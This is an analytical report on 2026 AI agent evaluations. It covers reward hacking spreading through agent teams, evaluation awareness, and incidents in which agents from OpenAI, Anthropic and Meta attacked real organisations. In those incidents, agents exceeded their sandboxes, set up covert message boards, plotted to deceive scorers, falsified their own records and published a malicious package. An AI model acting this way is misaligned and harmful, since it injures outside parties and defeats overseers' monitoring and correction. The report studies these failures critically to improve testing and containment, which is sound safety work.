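Researchers had put errors into agents' environments before, but they mostly measured whether the agent still finished its task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this as part of a broader study and found that most models coped well with faults such as a tool that timed out. The two studies scored different things, which may help explain the apparent contradiction with the meltdown results. An agent that gets past an error by unsafe means may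 still finish its task, and a test that only measures completion will count that as a success. The faults also differed, since many in the meltdown study left no legitimate way to complete the request.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how quickly agents become dependable by testing 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. GAIA sets research questions that need web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. They then calculated a reliability score based on whether the agent gets the same result each time, whether it copes with changes, and whether its stated confidence matches its success.

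For the first part, they measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task with

$$C = (2p - 1)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. The measure captures something that a test with one run per task can't show, which is whether an agent always fails on the same fifth of its tasks or fails on any task a fifth of the time. The first kind of agent is much easier to supervise, because people can learn which tasks to keep from it.

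Accuracy rose strongly over the 24 months, while reliability rose only a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists the same 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast arises because even the weakest agents score above 0.8 for coping with changes, which leaves the overall score less room to rise. The consistency results are harder to explain this way, because they remain well short of the maximum and larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones.

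Reliability in this sense does not include safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately so that an average can't hide rare disasters. The safety trend is better, with the newest models breaking the rules of the customer-service tasks markedly less often than older ones. The study therefore shows that a rising accuracy score is weak evidence that an agent will behave consistently from one run to the next, not that agents are becoming more dangerous.

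### Unlike prompts and unlike harnesses

Testers often choose prompts because they are difficult. Such prompts are useful for finding the worst a model can do, but they are a poor guide to what it will do for ordinary users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked this at OpenAI with real ChatGPT conversations. They examined types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half between one public release and the next. OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, all of which had made a model misbehave before, correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying a random sample of real conversations with the new model predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time.

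A prompt set drawn from past failures is also unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator and acting as if it had carried out a search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour before the release, but Williams and colleagues later found that an automatic review of replayed conversations would have revealed it. This happened in publicly deployed chat, where the prompt is most of what the model sees. For agents, the exact wording of a request may matter less than the situation. Rewording the request changed the meltdown rate by at most 17 percentage points, far less than changing the error did.

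Even with realistic prompts, a test can give the wrong result if the software around the model differs from the live product's. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the live product, and only a little to changes in what users were asking.

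The meltdown study also suggests that the harness affects how an agent misbehaves. When all four main harnesses ran GPT-5, Codex accounted for 85% of the false or unsupported claims, the HAL agent for 58% of the unauthorised contact with outsiders, and Magentic-One for 45% of the attempts to gain higher privileges. A developer that tested GPT-5 only in Codex would have seen most of the false or unsupported claims but much less of the unauthorised contact.

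Faults in a test harness can raise or lower agents' scores. When researchers at Princeton University audited their harness for GAIA, they found that agents could reach the correct answers in a folder they had access to and on public websites. Agents could also tell from file names which benchmark they were taking. These faults made agents look better than they were. But the harness also lacked software needed to open spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included one. The researchers fixed these faults before publishing their final results.

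### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the results will be too favourable, and the model will behave unexpectedly in real use no matter how many similar tests are run.

Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Each model's score was how often it ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only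 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A clue that an agent is being tested may lie in the task or in its surroundings. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses trajectories from real deployment tasks to separate the two. The distinction matters because testers can rewrite an artificial task fairly easily, but an artificial computer network may take much more work to improve.

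A model may be able to recognise a test when asked without thinking about tests during its work or changing its behaviour because of them. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 1% to 27% of runs in alignment tests, compared with 0.02% of real conversations. These figures probably understate how often models notice, since they may do so without writing it down.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust its own results. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to reduce its awareness of being tested, and its behaviour moved closer to what it does in real use. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers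 changed the awareness themselves.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, compared runs in which a model's reasoning mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the runs that mentioned a test were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others, and the difference was in the same direction for two other open-weight models. Yet *SayDo* concludes that awareness does not seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one run, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the correct response might be to refuse, but then carried out the dangerous instruction. The danger may also be easier to see in scenes that look like tests, which would produce the same difference even if awareness had no effect.

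A model may also behave worse when it believes its surroundings are simulated, because it may conclude that nothing it does will matter. Anthropic's models attacked real companies while writing that the targets were simulated, though Anthropic's replays suggest that this stated belief did not drive the attacks. Good behaviour put on for tests is a weak explanation for OpenAI's long-running model, because the NanoGPT failure happened during a test. The model didn't hide the behaviour from its testers, who had apparently never given earlier versions of the situation enough time or attention.

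### Agents in groups

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams that share files and build on each other's work. Two experimental studies published in November 2026 found that a team can behave much worse than its members do alone.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty automatic check that any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a check. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the check or report the fault. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and varied what agents could see of their teammates' work.

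Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. This rose to 94% when agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Early warnings from honest agents helped a lot, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat.

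Part of the apparent group effect came from the instructions. In teams where nobody had yet submitted anything, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible checks. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so testing agents individually could have revealed this if the tests had used the team's instructions. Those tests still could not have shown the effect of a teammate's example.

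Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over to new tasks. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem, and most of the carry-over disappeared when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a single faulty check, so the rates may not apply to other work.

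Teams can also fail because each member leaves a problem to someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching that many cases means treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, which already averages $1,080 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

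Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and at most 5 for the two weaker models. On a second job, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testers therefore can't infer much about a team's safety from a single agent's good result, or from the team's own good result on a different job.

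In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The same differences appeared in the recommender task but explained much less. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. Every agent in these teams had sensible instructions for its own part, but none was assigned to check the whole system, and this seems to have caused much of the trouble.

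### Was a long task an obvious thing to test?

OpenAI's conclusion that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour is hard to dispute as a general statement. There are too many combinations of task, tool, error and teammate to test them all, and few testers would have thought to check whether a chatbot was using its browser as a calculator. But internal use revealed the problems in OpenAI's model before any customer had access to it.

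But the argument does not explain why OpenAI missed these particular behaviours. It had built the model to work for very long periods, so the first thing to test was long tasks. OpenAI warns that evaluations "intended for shorter-horizon models" may miss such behaviour, which suggests that its own tests were designed for those models. It doesn't say whether it ran any tests lasting several hours before it gave staff access. Blocked networks and conflicting instructions are common in office work. The meltdown experiments cost about $1,250, a trivial sum for a large developer.

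Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI does not explain why its earlier safeguards caught the failures only after they had happened, or how the new ones would catch a kind of behaviour nobody has seen yet. Tests built from incidents work best against repeats of those incidents, so they should make another NanoGPT case less likely. But they can be built only after something has gone wrong, and that first failure may be serious. The day after it published its account, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which had also begun inside an evaluation.

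## What does the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show?

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it internally in July 2026, with the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work switched off. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

METR investigated the attack with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The research model is similar in size to Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

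From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. By the next day, some had found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way over the following days. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators do not know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging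 Face*).

### What were the agents after?

Each ExploitGym task hides a secret string, called a flag, which an agent should only be able to read by breaking into the target program. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that within four hours the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task, so they no longer needed to steal answers.

The agents held back these flags because they expected a second check. The published ExploitGym paper, which agents had read, describes an AI judge that checks an agent's record to see whether it used the intended flaw. METR understands that OpenAI had not included this judge, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the judge they expected. This led agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material that would reveal how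 the scorer worked.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents looked for solutions online. METR's investigators had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. They found that 97 of the agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The difference matters because a developer that believes its agents were stealing answers will lock the answers away, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

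The agents knew that they were out of bounds. In a sample of transcripts, METR found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an OpenAI agent did. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to get access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

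### Was the ability new?

The agents found and used previously unreported flaws in the package service and in Hugging Face's systems, then combined them with login credentials that people had left exposed online. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level control in several parts of the company's network. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

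Published tests had already shown some of the abilities involved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began, rates Sol's cybersecurity ability as "High", below the top level, "Critical". Sol could find vulnerabilities and build parts of an attack, but in testing it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports low success rates against current, widely used systems. The earlier GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious flaws that Sol found, so Irregular did not consider them evidence that Sol had crossed a new threshold. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI reports that Sol did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised earlier model, on a test of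 finding and reporting flaws.

Cheating had also made Sol's general ability hard to measure. Before the release, METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. When METR excluded the attempts in which Sol cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this estimate robust, and relied partly on other scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

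The attack looks much like what the system card said Sol could not do. But the research model carried out most of it, and OpenAI had published no evaluation of that model. Sol's agents also had help. One of them repeated a technique that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face worker, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to go further. The card may still be right about a Sol agent working alone.

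By May, agents were already known to find unplanned ways in. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested seven models with safeguards off. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the flaw it had been told to use. It captured the other 90 through a different flaw, usually one it had come across nearby. In rarer cases, an agent gave up on the assigned flaw as useless and searched the software for new ones. The test showed that leading models could find other flaws, and that some would look for them when they were stuck. Because all of this happened inside the test's own targets, it did not show that an agent would attack an outside company.

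The earlier tests had not shown a large group of agents working together. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks. Some of these experiments produced information only after the agent conducting them had stopped running, so an agent working alone could not have used the results. METR thinks that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones.

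METR cautions that it ran no experiments to measure how hard the milestones were, that the agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. A fair comparison would give a single agent as much computing power as the whole group used. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports trying this or testing an older model in the same environment. The evidence for a new ability is therefore good for the complete attack but weaker for the individual skills, several of which earlier models had.

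### Did training make the agents more inclined to cheat?

OpenAI searched the records of millions of past training and evaluation runs, knowing in hindsight what to look for. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of the cheating was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. In one of the runs that produced the research model, agents also probed the computers around them more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious messages, such as those sharing data that agents were not meant to share, increased sharply.

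Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so such cases could teach a model to treat boundaries as obstacles to get round.

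This is good evidence that propensity changed, but it does not show what caused the change. A model that becomes more skilful in training will also find more ways to cheat, so successful cheats may rise even if it is no more inclined to look for them. The rise in probing is stronger evidence of a change in propensity, because an agent can probe without succeeding. The most direct test of the cause would be to retrain a model without the rewarded cheats, which OpenAI does not report doing.

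Sol's system card contains a cleaner comparison, although Sol played the smaller part in the attack. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue recorded staff coding sessions from the same points. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when staff used Sol for real work. The rates were low in absolute terms. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort (the amount of thinking a model may do).

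In the attack too, agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI had run the ExploitGym agents at a range of levels of reasoning effort, some far higher than its products allow. Thinking longer may make a model less scrupulous, but a longer run also gives it more opportunities to overstep. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to count how often agents overstepped for each obstacle they met.

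Few of the agents OpenAI launched reached the board, but those that did were very likely to join the attack. METR counted 533 agents that were active there around the time the attack started, and more than 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. The total number launched is confidential, but if it was 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents on the board had found it while already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample. They could also see hundreds of others joining the attack, and in Vaid's experiments, seeing one successful cheat was enough to make most agents cheat.

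### Why does an impossible task lead to cheating?

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had answered correctly despite many attempts. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

An unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible. However, METR reports that the benchmark's creators believe about 30 to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. This is more than the 198 tasks that no model had solved, probably because agents can sometimes reach the flag through a different flaw and OpenAI's set-up did not check which one they used.

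An impossible task removes the reward for honest work. Suppose honest effort succeeds with probability $h$, and a cheat succeeds without detection with probability $c$. An agent that cares only about its score does better by cheating whenever

$$c > h.$$

On an ordinary task, where $h$ might be 0.6 and $c$ 0.05, honest work is a much better choice than cheating. On an impossible task $h$ is zero, so a cheat with any chance of success is better than continuing to work honestly. Stopping and reporting that the task cannot be done also scores zero. If the test gave credit $r$ for correctly reporting this, stopping would be better than cheating whenever $r$ was larger than $c$.

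The same problem affects training. If 100 attempts at a solvable task produce 50 honest successes and five successful cheats, about 9% of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training mostly reinforces honest work. If the task is impossible, only cheats can earn a reward. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. Even a small share of broken tasks could therefore have regularly rewarded the model for cheating.

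In ExploitGym, agents that were stuck looked online for instructions or other versions of the target software. This led them to the package service, where they noticed signs of other agents. Agents that had already seen the flag for their own task had a further incentive to help the group. They believed the judge would disqualify them for having seen it, so they had little to lose. One that agreed to sacrifice its run for an experiment reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

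But an impossible task is not enough by itself. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, and most of these never used the message board. Wang and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited. ExploitGym counts this as a failure even when the agent is right. Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, so someone who saw only the scores would think Opus 4.7 was simply the weaker model.

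This was an evaluation failure, but repairing the test is harder than it sounds. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, warned in their paper that some tasks might be impossible. They did not have a worked solution for every task because producing one is extremely difficult. OpenAI could have dropped the 198 unsolved tasks, but then it could not have noticed when a model finally solved one. It could instead have kept them and given credit for well-argued reports that a task is impossible. This would have rewarded honesty, but someone would have had to judge the reports.

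The clearer failure was in containment and monitoring. Anyone testing whether capable models can break into software must assume that the models may also attack the software around them, yet in this test thousands of agents were connected to a service they could all write to. OpenAI concedes that some early signals, dating back to May, could have prompted an earlier response. It has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

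### Would a public product have behaved the same way?

After the incident, OpenAI found that the public ChatGPT harness can reduce the rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, compared with a baseline run that used the brief, generic instructions OpenAI gives research models in evaluations. Its technical report also includes a preliminary finding that the production harness for Codex, its coding agent, can bring the rate below 1% of the baseline.

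Only the harness and instructions changed, so the drop mostly reflects propensity or opportunity. It suggests that the test conditions contributed heavily to the attack. OpenAI does not name the model it tested or give the rates, and "can fall" may describe the best result rather than the usual one. If the baseline was 30%, a 100-fold drop would leave three attempts in every 1,000 runs.

Public products also have filters. Wang and colleagues reran the ExploitGym tasks on GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked the agent before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it made no progress towards an attack. An ordinary customer who asked ChatGPT to do what these agents did would very probably have failed.

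Neither result shows much about an agent that starts on an innocent task. A filter for hacking requests is unlikely to react to a request to change the time on a social media post, yet the agent in that training task still took control of the machine. Businesses that build their own agents on OpenAI's models also write their own harnesses, which may lack the instructions that lowered the rate. Harnesses can also raise the risk. OpenAI found that Sol's overreach could be more pronounced when the standing instructions emphasised persistence.

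Codex has another safeguard, called auto-review, in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on some of the records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is encouraging for customers who switch it on, but the test replayed past attacks by agents that were not trying to get past this reviewer.

### A rare coincidence?

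OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. METR largely agrees on these factors and describes how impossible tasks led agents to the package service and from there to the message board.

The word "rare" is harder to accept, because these conditions were not independent accidents. If they had been, and each had occurred in one evaluation out of ten, all three would have coincided in one out of a thousand. But impossible tasks were a fixed part of ExploitGym, and OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and collaborate, then ran thousands of copies at once on a shared service. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 19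 July, agents using a different internal model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service.

OpenAI's description fits the scale of the event better than the behaviour behind it. No other known attack has involved hundreds of agents acting without authorisation, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it an "absolutely wild incident" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. But cheating, probing and improvised communication had all appeared in training before they combined in July. These behaviours could combine again in an evaluation that had no impossible tasks but obstructed its agents in some other way.

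The outside investigation cannot settle this, because OpenAI and METR agreed that it would not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

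The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, and their findings depended on how much access they had. On the second visit they worked with about 285 transcripts, which held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI gave them a set that covered a little over 90%. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI, however, states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different logs or different periods, but neither the investigators nor OpenAI explains the discrepancy.

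OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR states that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many others. Forlini notes that OpenAI has also not published the exact prompt. The investigators say the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, but outsiders cannot check whether other wording encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences.

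Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Their analyses contained mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent under study. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception but cannot rule it out. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges being aware while drafting that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

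The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers. This is sensible after such an incident, but it prevents the most useful experiments. To find out how much of the attack was due to the impossible tasks and how much to the model, someone would need to run the model again in a sealed copy of the test without those tasks.

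## When does a faulty test environment explain the behaviour?

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026. In six test runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them by the time of the disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

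The runs were part of Anthropic's pre-release model testing and took place in an environment built by Irregular, an outside tester. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, as in ExploitGym, in which the model had to find a hidden string (the flag). Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines they worked through could reach the open internet. The instructions set no limit on where to look for the flag.

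Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company in all four. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, broke in, downloaded users' details and deleted an account. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

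Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise's documents that a user at the fictional company would install a particular Python package. No package with that name existed yet on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one. Publishing it took well over a thousand actions, and at one point the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its login credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.

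Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

The sixth run used an internal research model. The environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

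### How much the fault explains

In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins more to the harness and operations than to alignment, a model's tendency to act as its developer intends, and there is a good case for this view. The models could not have reached outsiders without the open connection. Their task in the exercises was to attack something, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The break-ins also used basic techniques, so they are not evidence of a new ability.

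Anthropic also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. This may be optimistic, because the effect of reminders about scope faded quickly in its replays, and these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) strengthens the case for blaming the environment. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an extra instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In replays from the point where the model lost its target, it took this option every time, within four turns. The attack therefore depended on the lack of this option as well as on the open connection.

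The other is the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, saw that the task had become impossible and tried to abort. The abort command did not work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. If the command had worked, the run would probably have ended without a victim.

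Anthropic also tested its public products' defences on the records of the first three incidents. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three. Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding product that checks actions before they happen, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

### What the fault leaves unexplained

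The open connection allowed the models to attack strangers, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. When researchers stopped the record at various points during the attack and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When they asked who had given the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. Unprompted, it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays. Poor instructions were part of the reason, since an explicit ban stopped the behaviour completely. But people also leave a lot out of their instructions when they give agents ordinary work.

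Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, although the false instruction about internet access probably contributed to it. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged up to 88% of the time, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to roughly 15% by about the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. That evidence did not stop Mythos 5 from publishing by its original route, but a line explicitly stating that a host was on the public internet did. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

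In its July disclosure, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had recognised a real target and stopped. It found this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, in which the models had different tasks and saw different evidence about what was real. The warning was sound, because the research model rarely stopped in replays. When Anthropic later ran eight models through the same kinds of simulated test, the newest did not always do best. The table lists them roughly from oldest to newest.

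| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | Attempt to leave the sandbox during other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models were much less likely to try to leave the sandbox. In the hacking exercise, though, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 behaved somewhat better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5 behaved far worse than any of them. An AI auditor adapted each exercise as it ran and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the conditions were not identical and the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Even so, a range from 12% to 82% is too wide for the environment alone to explain.

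The way Anthropic trained Mythos 5 may partly explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic trained one version on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, rewarding it only for accepting failure. It trained another version without these tasks and also penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour.

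A later experiment supports this. Anthropic gave more of these practice tasks to a copy of the model from midway through training. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1. Both faced the same scenarios, so the gap is good evidence that training changed how the model responds to a given environment.

### Similar cases at Meta and Google

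A second developer had a problem with Irregular's test environment. On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that one of the company's models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access, in a statement quoted by Willison. Irregular denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox and called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment.

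Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta questioning the company's "internal deployment safeguards". But the break-in happened in a test, and an outside company had made the configuration error, so it shows little about how Meta's own staff use the model. Meta's account also leaves out what the model believed about its target. The account is good evidence that more than one developer's model could reach outsiders from this environment, but not of how Meta's model compares with Anthropic's.

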